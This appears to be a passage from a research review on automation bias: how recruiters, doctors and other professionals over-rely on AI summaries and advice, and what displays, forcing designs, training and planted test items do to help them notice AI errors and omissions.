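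Most said that they made the decisions and that AI handled low-level tasks, but their descriptions of the work were less clear-cut. One called an AI screening tool a filter that saved her time, and said she did not need to double-check the people it removed. Another "almost blindly" forwarded the 15% of applicants that an AI agent had approved, but still felt in control because she was responsible for the result and had told the agent what to do.

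AI also shaped what recruiters looked for, which is why Surati and colleagues call it an "invisible architect" of hiring. One team used it to turn a conversation with a hiring manager into themes, interview questions and scoring guides, and then made few changes to them. If a scoring guide leaves out a quality that the job requires, an interviewer can fill in every box without asking about it. Similarly, in the car experiment by Sanbonmatsu and colleagues, people took their criteria from the description in front of them.

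The interviews describe several points where a fact could be lost without anyone noticing. One recruiter had AI summarise each applicant's answers and put the summary in the file for the hiring manager. The full transcript was available, but people very rarely read it. Another recruiter asked for a summary of an applicant's experience with large corporate clients and copied the result into the scorecard. The answer to such a narrow request could easily leave out something more important from the same conversation, as happened when Shin asked models about a lung nodule.

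A recruiter who conducted the interview may remember what the summary left out, but the hiring manager, who wasn't there, can't. Recruiters may also become less able to spot omissions if they take fewer notes, because they would have less to compare the summary with. One participant doubted that new recruiters took as many notes as their predecessors.

Relying on human judgment instead of the AI does not always improve decisions. Some recruiters distrusted applications that looked too polished, suspected that AI had written them, and fell back on gut instinct and "vibe checks". One participant credited ChatGPT with correcting her bias. She had been reluctant to hire an applicant whom a colleague knew, but changed her mind after the applicant was shortlisted by ChatGPT and did well on the assessments.

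Surati and colleagues did not compare any summary with its transcript or look for suitable applicants among those the software rejected. The interviews therefore show how recruiters could miss something, but can't establish whether they did. The recruiters may also use "control" to mean setting the criteria and being responsible for the outcome, which is control in one sense even if they don't read every file.

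The sample can't be used to estimate how common these habits are. The researchers messaged 560 people on LinkedIn, 19 of whom took part, and recruited three more through personal contacts and referrals. All 22 participants had used generative AI for hiring. Some may have played down their reliance on it, although the interviewers tried to make it easy to admit. Many also described pressure from managers to use AI more, so habits that look like trust in the tool may partly reflect that pressure.

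### A nursing-home stay of 16.6 days

Pressure from an employer is also central to the dispute over nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth. The tool uses the records of earlier patients to estimate how long a patient will need care in a nursing home after leaving hospital. *Denied by AI* (2023), by Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the news outlet STAT, describes an 85-year-old woman in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder, for whom the tool predicted a stay of 16.6 days. Her insurer, a different company that used naviHealth's services, stopped paying on the 17th day. Her medical notes recorded severe pain and showed she could not dress or use a walker without help.

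An estimate to a tenth of a day looks more exact than it may be, because the decimal can come from averaging alone. If five similar patients stayed for 10, 12, 14, 17 and 30 days, their average stay is 16.6 days, and a reader who sees only the average won't know that one patient needed 30.

Families of UnitedHealth members sued the company in a Minnesota federal court in November 2023, in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. They allege that it used the tool to override doctors' judgments and cut off care that patients needed. UnitedHealth denies this. It says that the tool is only a guide to the care a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions, and that the company's decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. In February 2025 the judge dismissed some of the claims and allowed the breach of contract claims to proceed, without deciding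 whether the allegations were true.

Even if the families are right, the case may not be automation bias. Ross and Herman also reported that managers told naviHealth staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, which is about four hours for a prediction of 16.6 days. An employee with that target could know that a patient needed more time and still follow the estimate.

According to the complaint, patients won more than 90% of appeals against these denials, but only about 0.2% of members appeal. At that rate, 10,000 denials would lead to about 20 appeals and at least 18 reversals. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the reversals are a poor guide to whether the other 9,980 or so denials were correct.

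## Trials of displays that show gaps, uncertainty and detail

The map on the Royal Majesty looked normal after the ship lost its satellite signal, and the hotline tool in Allegheny County showed ordinary-looking scores when some of its inputs were false zeros. A display that revealed the gap might have helped in both cases. Researchers have tested several such designs, as well as warnings, explanations and links to sources. They planted wrong advice to test a warning light for physicians and explanations of an AI's car valuations. They also tested how people handle missing information, using charts that lacked some values and reminders of information a model doesn't have. Work on a map of source documents also tested this to some extent.

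### What a mark is worth to a recruiter

In the earlier shortlist example, software ranks 200 applicants, shortlists 10 and cannot read 40 of the files. Those 40 files include two suitable applicants on average. Suppose they include exactly two, and the recruiter has time to read 20 of the 190 rejected files.

If the recruiter picks the 20 at random, the chance of missing both people is

170/190 × 169/189 ≈ 0.80,

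so the recruiter finds at least one of them about 20% of the time. If the software marks the 40 files "not read by the system" and the recruiter picks 20 of those, the chance of missing both is

20/40 × 19/39 ≈ 0.24,

and the recruiter finds at least one about 76% of the time. Without the marks, the recruiter would have to read about 96 files to do as well.

The mark has to be on the files themselves. A message such as "40 files could not be read" might lead the recruiter to look further, but if it doesn't identify the files, 20 random picks still have a 20% chance of success.

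Marks help only with the kind of loss they identify. In the Graz experiment, the software underrated an applicant because it did not recognise the title "Magister". The software had read that file, so it would not have marked it. If both suitable people were missed this way, a recruiter who used all 20 picks on marked files would find neither, which is worse than choosing at random. It therefore makes sense to keep a few picks for unmarked files.

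### Charts with missing values

The calculation assumes that people use the marks sensibly. In *Where's My Data?*, Song and Szafir (2018) tested how people respond to different ways of showing missing data. They recruited 303 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person saw dozens of line graphs or bar charts of tweets per minute over an hour. Some charts were complete, and others lacked 10%, 20% or 30% of their 60 values. Depending on the experiment, people judged which half-hour had the higher average or the larger rate of change. They also rated their confidence and the quality of the data.

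The researchers either left the missing values out of the chart or filled them in with estimates, which they displayed in several ways. The table shows some of the results for judging averages. The quality ratings run from 1 to 7, and the accuracy figures count the filled-in values as part of the data.

| How the chart showed missing values | Line graphs: rated quality | Line graphs: correct answers | Bar charts: rated quality | Bar charts: correct answers |
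|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 3.60 | 74.0% | 3.60 | 76.4% |
| Filled in, in a bright colour | 4.30 | 77.0% | 4.71 | 83.2% |
| Filled in, with error bars | 4.53 | 76.5% | 4.82 | 81.5% |
| Filled in, with dashed outlines | – | – | 4.32 | 75.4% |

With line graphs, display type made no significant difference to accuracy. With bar charts, people answered more accurately when the estimates were shown in colour or with error bars than with dashed outlines. Song and Szafir suggest that people may leave out faint or broken bars when they average the values by eye.

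How the researchers filled the gaps also affected accuracy. When they filled gaps in line graphs with zeros, people correctly identified the half-hour with the higher average 72.9% of the time, judged by the real values that remained. When they instead drew a straight line between neighbouring values, people were correct 80.7% of the time. A filled-in zero is especially hard to spot on a bar chart, where it looks the same as a real zero or a missing bar.

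People had a higher opinion of the data when the chart highlighted the estimates than when it left gaps, though the same amount was missing. This could be a problem if a neat estimate makes people less cautious than a visible gap would. Song and Szafir suggest that error bars joined to the rest of the line may keep people's opinion of the data high even as more of it goes missing, but say this needs further testing.

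The experiment did not test whether people notice gaps, because the researchers told participants that some values were missing and showed them an example of each display. The values were also missing at random, whereas England's missing COVID-19 cases came mostly from the last few days of a rising wave. Estimates based on England's published figures would therefore have looked plausible but been too low.

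Song, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effects of Visualizing Missing Values on Visual Data Exploration*, gave 18 people a less artificial task, choosing a portfolio from 81 stocks, some of which lacked figures such as earnings per share. Participants compared the stocks on a chart that plotted any two measures against each other. For nine of them, the chart left out any stock that lacked either measure, and a line of text gave the number left out. For the other nine, the chart replaced each missing value with an estimate based on the three most similar stocks, with error bars.

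Six of the nine people who saw only a count had difficulty working out which stocks or figures were missing, and people in this group often abandoned their original plan for choosing stocks. People who saw the estimates tended to keep to their plan and said they felt confident in their choices. One said they had deliberately included a stock with a missing value.

The estimates did not seem to make the task harder. Average mental demand was 7.3 out of 10 with the estimates and 8.2 with the count, but the sample was small and the difference was not statistically significant. Five of the 18 people wanted to see details of the missing information only on request. The researchers did not report whether either group chose better stocks, so it is unclear whether the greater confidence was justified.

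A similar display might suit job applicants. In the earlier example, the best estimate of the overall score for an applicant with one missing test score was 76. If a ranked list showed only that 76 and a rival's 79, the recruiter could not tell how uncertain the comparison was. Adding a bar from 60 to 92.5, the range of overall scores if the missing score is between 30 and 95, would show that the rival is not clearly better.

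The alternative is to leave the score blank, which many people seem to prefer. AbdElazim, Islam and Milani (2026), in *The Human Factor in Data Cleaning*, asked 51 people what to do about a missing income in the record of an unpaid volunteer, for whom zero was a reasonable guess. Participants tended to leave it blank. AbdElazim and colleagues interpret this as a bias toward doing nothing, but there is a good reason to leave the income blank. The next reader can then see that nobody recorded it, and won't mistake a guessed zero for a fact.

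None of these experiments involved professionals working with their own data. *To Measure What Isn't There* (2025) identifies more realistic evaluation as one of the remaining challenges for research on displays of missing data.

### Reminders of what the model cannot see

A gap in a model's inputs is harder to mark than a gap in a chart, because the designer has to know what the model lacks. Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) report in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* that interviewed hotline workers were unsure what information their tool had and wanted more help with this.

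The same paper reports a test of such help, in which 664 people in the United States predicted the sale prices of houses in Ames, Iowa. They saw a model's prediction and a list of each house's features, some of which the model had no access to. Participants first practised on 12 houses and saw the true price after each, then predicted the prices of 12 more without feedback in the main task. Some learned during practice that the model lacked certain features. Others also saw reminders naming those features during the main task.

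This was an easy test involving missing information. The model's output did not take relevant facts into account, but people could see those facts without searching for them.

People who saw the reminders were more likely to combine the model's prediction with their own judgment, but their predictions were no more accurate. Among people with less experience of browsing homes for sale, learning about the gaps only during practice reduced accuracy. Reminders during the main task lessened this harm. In every group, people using the model predicted prices more accurately than the model did alone.

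One possible reason for the disappointing result is that people who know a feature is missing may still not know how much to adjust for it. Suppose houses in poor condition sell for $20,000 less than others on average, and a model has data on a house's age but not its condition. Because old houses are often in poor condition, the model has already lowered its prediction for an old house by $12,000. If that house is in poor condition, the right correction is to subtract another $8,000. A person who subtracts the full $20,000 ends up $12,000 too low, which is a larger error than making no correction.

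This difficulty is less likely to arise when the missing fact is enough to determine the decision. A doctor who learns that a patient is allergic to penicillin can choose another drug without working out how much weight to give the allergy. Reminders might therefore work better for decisive facts than they did for house prices, but the experiment did not include any such facts.

A reminder also covers only the gaps that its designer foresaw. The reminder "This tool does not read scanned letters" could lead a doctor to the scanned letter that mentions the allergy, but no designer could have written one in advance about what a particular patient's daughter said in May.

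### A traffic light for AI advice

A warning can instead point to advice that is probably wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the trial of warning cues mentioned earlier, tested this with 72 physicians trained in AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

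The design combined a fixed figure at the top of the screen, showing ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, with a rating and a coloured light for each recommendation. According to the trial's registered plan, three models rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above this but below 100%, and green if all three models rated their confidence at 100%.

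Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score covered all six cases, so if the cues helped only with the three that contained errors, the gain on those was about 15 points. The interval includes both a very small benefit and a large one.

Physicians saw the accuracy figure and the light together, so the trial can't separate their effects. The light seems more likely to have produced most of the effect, because the accuracy figure was the same for every case and could not help physicians identify the faulty ones. Little extra computing is needed, since each recommendation requires only three more ratings. The demand on physicians' attention could be greater in a clinic, where far fewer than half the recommendations would probably contain serious errors, so a larger share of the red lights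 would be false alarms.

One of the three raters was GPT-5.1, the model whose advice the physicians were reading. This could weaken the warning. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80%, and the two outside models rate a recommendation at 70% and 80%. Their average is 75%, so the light would be red. If GPT-5.1 rates its own advice at 100%, the average of all three rises to 83% and the light turns orange. Using only outside models would avoid this problem. Letting the lowest rating set the colour would also avoid it, but would cause more false alarms.

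The problem is harder when the outside models are missing the same information as the adviser. Suppose an LLM recommends a drug based on a summary that leaves out the patient's kidney disease. The drug is a sensible choice for the patient as described, so other models that read the same summary would have good reason to approve it, and the doctor might see a green light.

More raters would not solve this. Let s be the share of faulty recommendations that are faulty only because of a fact none of the models received. Let q be the chance that a model misses any other fault, and assume that the models make their mistakes independently. The chance that all n models miss the fault is then

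s + (1 − s) × qⁿ.

If s is 30% and q is 20%, one model misses 44% of the faults. Three models together miss about 31%, and adding more cannot bring the figure below 30%. Models probably also share some mistakes about the facts they do receive, so extra models would help less than the formula suggests.

The remedy is to give at least one rater the original record. Shin's checking model could catch the missing emergency findings because it had the original scan description as well as the narrow report. The physician trial planted errors in the advice and did not test what happens when the adviser and its raters lack the same information. A green light might then be worse than no light, because it would give the doctor a reason to stop looking.

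### Words and colours for uncertainty

An AI answer can also show the model's uncertainty, either in words ("this is probably an infection") or by highlighting uncertain passages. Steyvers and colleagues found that people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording reflected the model's confidence. Highlighting helped users of an LLM search tool spot wrong information.

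The benefit of showing uncertainty depends on the design. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) cites several experiments with highlighting and uncertain wording, in which only some types of cue helped people judge when to rely on the model. *Missing Pieces* (2024), a field study of gig drivers who used an aid that estimated earnings, found that the effects on trust and reliance varied with how the aid presented uncertainty.

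How much an uncertainty cue helps depends partly on how well it separates good answers from bad ones. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and marks 20 answers as uncertain. If 15 of the marked answers are wrong, a user who checks them and corrects the errors is left with 5 wrong answers. If the marks are random, checking the same number of answers removes about 4 errors and leaves 16. If the model hedges every sentence, the hedges don't help the user decide what to check.

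General information about an AI's accuracy may also help people decide when to rely on it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people who were told how accurate the AI was did better than people who saw heatmaps, which use colour to show which parts of the input mattered to a prediction. The accuracy information helped people recognise when the AI was likely to do better than they would. But the AI in that experiment consistently outperformed people, so they had little to gain from knowing when to depart from its advice.

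All these cues concern statements the model has made. If each of a summary's 15 sentences is 99% likely to be right, those figures still don't show whether the summary left out something it needed. Showing uncertainty about completeness would require a different cue, such as the share of the patient's notes that the software read.

### Explanations

Explanations are meant to help people judge advice by showing the reasons for it. A good explanation also makes the advice easier to check. In the earlier example, the check wasn't worth doing because it cost 5 and would avoid an expected loss of only 2.5. An equally thorough check that cost 1 would be worth doing.

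An applicant's low score might come with the explanation "no degree found". The recruiter can check the CV in a few seconds and see that the software missed a degree listed as "Magister". An explanation such as "weak match on leadership" is much harder to check, because the recruiter has to read the application and form an opinion. The first explanation also shows which information the software looked for and didn't find.

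However, Holstein and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations led people to accept large errors that they might otherwise have noticed. In a more recent experiment on why this happens, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (*Unveiling the hidden layer*, 2026) asked 200 people online whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. People first decided alone, then saw an AI's answer and could change their minds. About half also saw an explanation of how the car's features had affected the AI's answer. The researchers altered some of the AI's inputs so that it was right only half the time.

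On average, people switched from a right answer to a wrong one for 1.0 of the 12 cars and from a wrong answer to a right one for 0.6. Consulting this deliberately poor AI therefore reduced their score by about 0.4 correct answers, or 3 percentage points.

Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency can increase harmful reliance. Their evidence comes mainly from how transparent people felt the AI was, not from whether they saw explanations. The paper's correlations imply that people with explanations made, on average, about 0.29 more harmful switches and 0.08 more helpful ones over the 12 cars. Neither difference is statistically significant, so the explanations may do some harm, but the experiment does not establish that they do.

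The link with perceived transparency is stronger, and the paper's statistical model divides it into three parts. People who found the AI more transparent were less likely to make harmful switches once the analysis took account of two other attitudes. But they also tended to think the AI more competent and to hold it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes went with more harmful switches. The three parts add up to

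−0.255 + 0.211 + 0.217 = 0.173.

The overall link with helpful switches was almost the same, at 0.174, so people who felt they understood the AI were more likely to follow it whether it was right or wrong. The researchers could randomly assign explanations but not feelings, and they asked about feelings only after people had judged all the cars. Some people may have rated the AI as clear and competent because they had already decided to follow it.

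The experiment tested explanations only against wrong advice. An explanation of this type lists the features that affected the AI's answer, so it can't include a feature that the AI never received. If a car has been in a crash and the AI has no accident records, the explanation may correctly list the car's age, mileage and brand. A mechanic might notice that the list omits accidents, but a less knowledgeable buyer might assume it covers everything that matters, as students did with the short list of features in the car experiment by Sanbonmatsu and colleagues.

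### Links from a summary to its sources

Links to sources make a summary easier to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, participants looked for sources to verify an LLM's answers, so people appear to want such links. A doctor who doubts that a patient takes a certain drug can click on the sentence and read the original note, which is much faster than searching the record.

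The links do not make omissions easier to find. Karkehabadi and colleagues point out that missing information leaves no text in the summary to inspect, so there is nothing to link. Suppose a summary has 15 sentences, each linked to two sentences in a 580-sentence record. A doctor who reads only the linked sentences will read 30, or about 5% of the record. The links lead to facts that are already in the summary, so an omitted fact is somewhere in the other 95%, and the doctor will see it only if it happens to be near a linked sentence.

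Checking every link could even be misleading. A doctor who checks all 30 sentences and finds no errors has good evidence that the summary is accurate, but may also assume it is complete.

A display that includes the unused sources could help with this. Xu, Liu and colleagues built one that shows a summary of many documents beside a map of those documents, with lines from each claim to the passages that support or contradict it. They tested two ways of arranging the map (*Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, 2026).

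In one arrangement, documents on similar topics are close together. The software then places each summary sentence at a weighted average of the positions of the documents that support it:

position of sentence = Σ (weight of document × position of document).

If a summary sentence draws 75% of its support from a document at position 2 on one axis and 25% from a document at position 6, it appears at 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3 on that axis. If a cluster of documents has no summary sentences nearby, the summary has probably neglected that topic. In the paper's example, the summary sentences appear around documents on global infrastructure, while a group of documents on dark matter and scramjet engines has none near it.

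The other arrangement puts the documents most relevant to the summary closest to it, in the same order as the sentences they support. Xu and colleagues compared both maps with an ordinary list of documents that had the same links to evidence. People answered more accurately overall with either map and found the work less demanding. The gains were clearest in tasks about which documents were relevant. Arranging the documents by relevance gave the best overall balance of accuracy, speed, confidence and workload.

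These results are encouraging for finding missing topics, but the maps are less suited to finding a single missing fact. The relevance map ranks each document by the one sentence in it that best matches the summary. A hospital letter that supports the patient's diagnosis would therefore appear close to the summary, even if the summary left out the letter's warning about penicillin. The letter would probably also appear near the sentences that draw on it on the topic map, so the doctor would have no visual sign that the warning was missing.

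To expose a single omission, a display would have to start from the source and show which important sentences have no counterpart in the summary. Lin and colleagues define an omission in much this way, and their detector could identify such sentences. At 15 words per sentence and 200 words a minute, a doctor would need about 44 minutes to read 580 sentences, but 45 seconds to read the detector's ten strongest candidates.

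## Trials of review procedures, training and accountability

A detector that lists likely omissions helps only if the doctor reads the list and acts on it. Employers can also leave the screen as it is and change how staff use it, for example by requiring them to decide before seeing the AI's answer, training them on its failures or adding a second reviewer. Most trials of these procedures gave participants wrong advice. Two older experiments also included cases where the system failed to give an alert, and in both, training that reduced one kind of error had no effect on the other.

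### Deciding before the advice appears

Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they can take advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 people in the United States. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements.

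The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals. Each time, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing another one. For a plate of salmon, broccoli and rice, it might list only the salmon and broccoli and suggest replacing the broccoli, although people could see the rice in the photograph.

Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. In the three forcing versions, people had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the advice. These versions did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

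| Average result | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to replace, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Replaced the ingredient the AI wrongly suggested | – | 64% | 48% |
| Also chose the best replacement, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice immediately did 41 percentage points worse than people with no AI. Forcing reduced that gap to 22 points.

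Over all the meals, forcing made almost no difference, which suggests that it made people slightly less likely to accept good advice. The table implies that they found the right ingredient in about 67% of the meals where the AI was right, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice immediately. If the AI is wrong on a share p of meals, the average effect of forcing is then about

19p − 5(1 − p) = 24p − 5

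points, which is positive only when p is above roughly 21%. This threshold is very approximate, because it depends on a small difference between rounded figures. But forcing is clearly more valuable with an unreliable tool, or when a wrong decision does much more harm than a right one does good.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple ones (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale), but ratings of trust, difficulty and willingness to use the system often did not differ significantly. The paper's abstract describes a clearer trade-off between effectiveness and popularity than these ratings show, based largely on correlations. People who trusted and liked the AI more did worse when it was wrong, but some may have liked it more because they hadn't noticed its mistakes.

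Buçinca and colleagues also conclude that forcing was more useful to people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised how often these people found the right ingredient from 8% to 29%. For everyone else, the rate rose from 9% to 26%, so both groups became much better at noticing what the AI had missed. The groups differed in how often they got the complete answer right. The first group improved from 2% to 11% and the others from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

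Asking people to decide before they see the AI's output is harder to apply to summaries. Participants could judge a photograph in seconds, but a doctor has to read a patient's record to form an independent opinion, and the summary is supposed to save that time. A doctor who reads only the summary before deciding will miss any facts it omits. The procedure suits people who already know the case, such as a recruiter who conducted the interview and could write down a verdict before opening the AI's summary.

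Even people with an independent opinion may approve a faulty output. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos against their own. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They seldom changed their own ratings, revising 21% when the AI's rating contained a planted error and 17% when it was correct. An organisation would therefore have been fairly safe from the AI's errors if it used the experts' own ratings, but would have let through more than half of the planted errors if it used the AI's ratings after the experts had approved them.

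### Questions about what the AI assumed

Software can also show users questions to answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested this with 214 people who used an LLM for writing tasks. The LLM produced a draft and a plan of the steps behind it. Before reviewing the draft, some participants answered questions about what the plan assumed, some considered how the result would change if a step were different, some did both, and a control group did neither.

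The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so a company that asked its staff which to use might pick the less effective type. Using both types together may have been unhelpful or even harmful.

Asking what an LLM's plan assumes seems a good way to find omissions, but it can reveal only those that follow from the plan. If an LLM plans to summarise customer complaints by "grouping the emails by topic", someone who asks what this assumes may realise that many customers complain by phone. A doctor who reads a plan to "summarise the patient's recent notes" might think to look at older ones, but couldn't tell from the plan that the summary will drop a sentence from last week.

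Ghosh and colleagues also describe Fischer and colleagues' taxonomy of Socratic questions that software could present, such as questions that prompt people to examine their reasons. The taxonomy is a guide for designers, not evidence that the questions improve decisions. Ghosh and colleagues report that overreliance fell in experiments with other designs, which made people reconstruct part of the AI's reasoning or compare its choice with a plausible alternative.

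Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes that software stop recommending an answer and instead show the evidence for and against each option a person is considering. A recruiter might see two reasons to reject the top applicant, for example. This could reduce commission errors, but a certificate the software never processed would be missing from both lists, and a balanced display may look even more complete than a recommendation. A useful trial would remove a decisive fact from the evidence and compare how often people found that fact with each design.

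### Training on the aid's failures

Training can let people experience an aid's failures instead of only hearing about them. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid announced faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For half the students, the aid missed two of the ten faults during training, and an experimenter made sure they learned about both.

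The students then worked for 100 minutes. The aid handled nine faults correctly before missing the tenth. It later missed another fault and gave a wrong diagnosis at the end.

When the aid first missed a fault, 80% of the students who had only heard a warning failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. Those who had experienced misses had also checked the system more often while the aid was silent, opening about 19 readings a minute instead of 14. The difference in missed faults is large, but the size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only about a dozen students.

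By the second miss, 22% of the students who had only heard a warning failed to notice it, almost the same as the 18% in the other group. Experiencing one miss seems to have taught them what the others learned in training, probably because a missed fault soon had visible effects on the spacecraft. A doctor reading a summary that omits an allergy may see no effect, so training would have to reveal the omission, for example by showing the summary and then the sentence it left out.

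The training did not protect students against the wrong diagnosis. About 74% of all students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. One in five of those who followed it had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong.

In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, students who received wrong diagnoses in training later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not check the system more while the aid was silent. So training people on wrong advice does not seem to make them look for what the aid has missed. If this applies to LLMs, a course that teaches doctors to spot hallucinations may do little to help them find omissions, and they would need practice with both.

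Telling people about automation bias has a similarly narrow effect. In a second experiment in Skitka's report to NASA, students did a shorter version of the simulated flying task, in which the automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Students who had learned about omission and commission errors followed an average of 2.6 wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed about as many unannounced events as everyone else. Telling students they must verify every instruction had no significant effect on either kind of error, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each message.

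Training can reduce errors from automation bias, but many remain. It reduced commission errors in Skitka's experiment and omission errors in the one by Bahner and colleagues, but the physicians who took a 20-hour course still followed wrong advice. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is true if "prevent" means eliminate, but it is too pessimistic about what training can achieve.

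### A second person

The same experiment by Skitka, published as *Automation bias and errors* (2000), compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew and the other helped watch for events while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as the students working alone.

On average, students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or about 31%. If two people watched independently and each had a 31% chance of missing an event, both would miss it only

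0.31 × 0.31 ≈ 10%

of the time, so a pair would miss about 0.6 events instead of 1.85. The pairs did nowhere near that well. The multiplication problems may have distracted the second student, or each student may have relied on the other as well as on the aid. Some events may also have been hard for anyone to notice.

Adding a second reviewer is unlikely to help much if both reviewers look at the same summary and each assumes the other has checked the record. It might work better to give one reviewer the record without the summary, then compare the two accounts. This would take far more time, so it makes most sense for a sample of cases or for decisions where an omission could do serious harm.

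### Being answerable for the decision

Accountability seems to help in some forms but not others. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that students made fewer errors when they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Mosier and colleagues did not find this effect when they imposed accountability on professional pilots. Pilots who felt accountable did better, but they may simply have been more careful people.

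Professionals usually already know that they are responsible, so reminding them may add little. In the Graz dashboard experiment, telling people that data protection law made them responsible did not significantly increase their checking. Having someone later review how they reached the decision may matter more. A manager can do this by asking to see which page of the record ruled out an allergy, whereas a signature under "I have reviewed this case" shows only that the person signed.

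### Planted test items

Airport security officers may search thousands of bags without seeing a weapon, and people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) describe how airports check whether officers are still looking, using software that inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into the X-ray images of passengers' bags. Many countries require this. When an officer spots a planted threat, the software immediately displays a message that it was a test. Officers whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training.

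The main purpose of planting items has so far been to train and monitor staff. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* examines whether planted items can also make people better at finding rare real targets, including targets that look different from the planted ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues point out that some planted images look unrealistic, which could make them less effective. Officers who can recognise the planted images may learn to look for those rather than for real targets.

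A hospital could do something similar with omissions by removing an allergy from some summaries, noting whether the doctor finds it in the patient's record, and revealing the test before the doctor prescribes anything. Using old cases would be safer, although doctors who know they are taking a test may be more careful than usual. The edited summary would have to read smoothly, because an obvious gap would make the test too easy.

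The results could help the hospital estimate how many real omissions its doctors miss. If they find 40% of the planted omissions and report 20 real ones in the same month, there were probably about

20 / 0.40 = 50

real omissions, 30 of which nobody reported. This assumes that real omissions are as easy to find as planted ones. If they are harder, the true number is higher.

The hospital should be careful about judging individual doctors this way. A doctor who finds 4 of 10 planted omissions has a measured rate of 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 74%. If a whole department found 40 of 100, the interval would run from about 30% to 50%.

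Tests need to include deletions as well as false statements. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 errors, and the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were deletions. Litvak tested software, but human reviewers face the same difficulty with deletions. The pooled result is better evidence for using independent reviewers than the experiment with pairs of students, at least for errors that leave a trace in the text.

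### Advice aimed at likely mistakes

Software could also give advice that is most useful where people tend to go wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested this with 1,083 people who each made 25 simulated hiring decisions. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, but the software's advice was based only on the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. All the applicants for engineering jobs were good, as were 60% of those for sales and 40% of those for communications.

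Standard software would recommend the decision that was most often right for each type. McLaughlin and Spiess also designed "complementary" advice, which ignored the engineers because people could judge them without help. Two other versions gave no advice on types B and C.

| Type of advice | Hire | Reject | No advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | All types | 69.5% |
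| Standard | B, C, D, E | A | – | 76.2% |
| Standard, sometimes silent | D, E | A | B, C | 78.8% |
| Complementary | B, C, D | A, E | – | 81.6% |
| Complementary, sometimes silent | D | A, E | B, C | 80.1% |

The complementary advice did best, although its lead over the version that sometimes gave no advice could be due to chance. The experiment supports designing advice around people's likely mistakes, but it doesn't show that software should withhold advice when people can manage alone.

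The experiment's results on missing information are also fairly encouraging. The software had no data on which job an applicant wanted, and people often corrected for this by hiring engineers it had recommended rejecting. But every screen reminded them what information the software lacked, and they could see that information themselves. Readers of an AI summary rarely have either the reminder or the missing information.

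Complementary advice could do harm if people followed it too closely. It recommended rejecting every type E applicant, including the engineers, all of whom were good. One recruiter interviewed by Surati and colleagues forwarded an AI's choices "almost blindly", and such a recruiter would do better with the standard advice for engineers. People also need to understand what the advice is for. Of the 961 participants who received advice, 376 got at least one question about their software wrong, and in this group the differences between the types of advice were largely insignificant.

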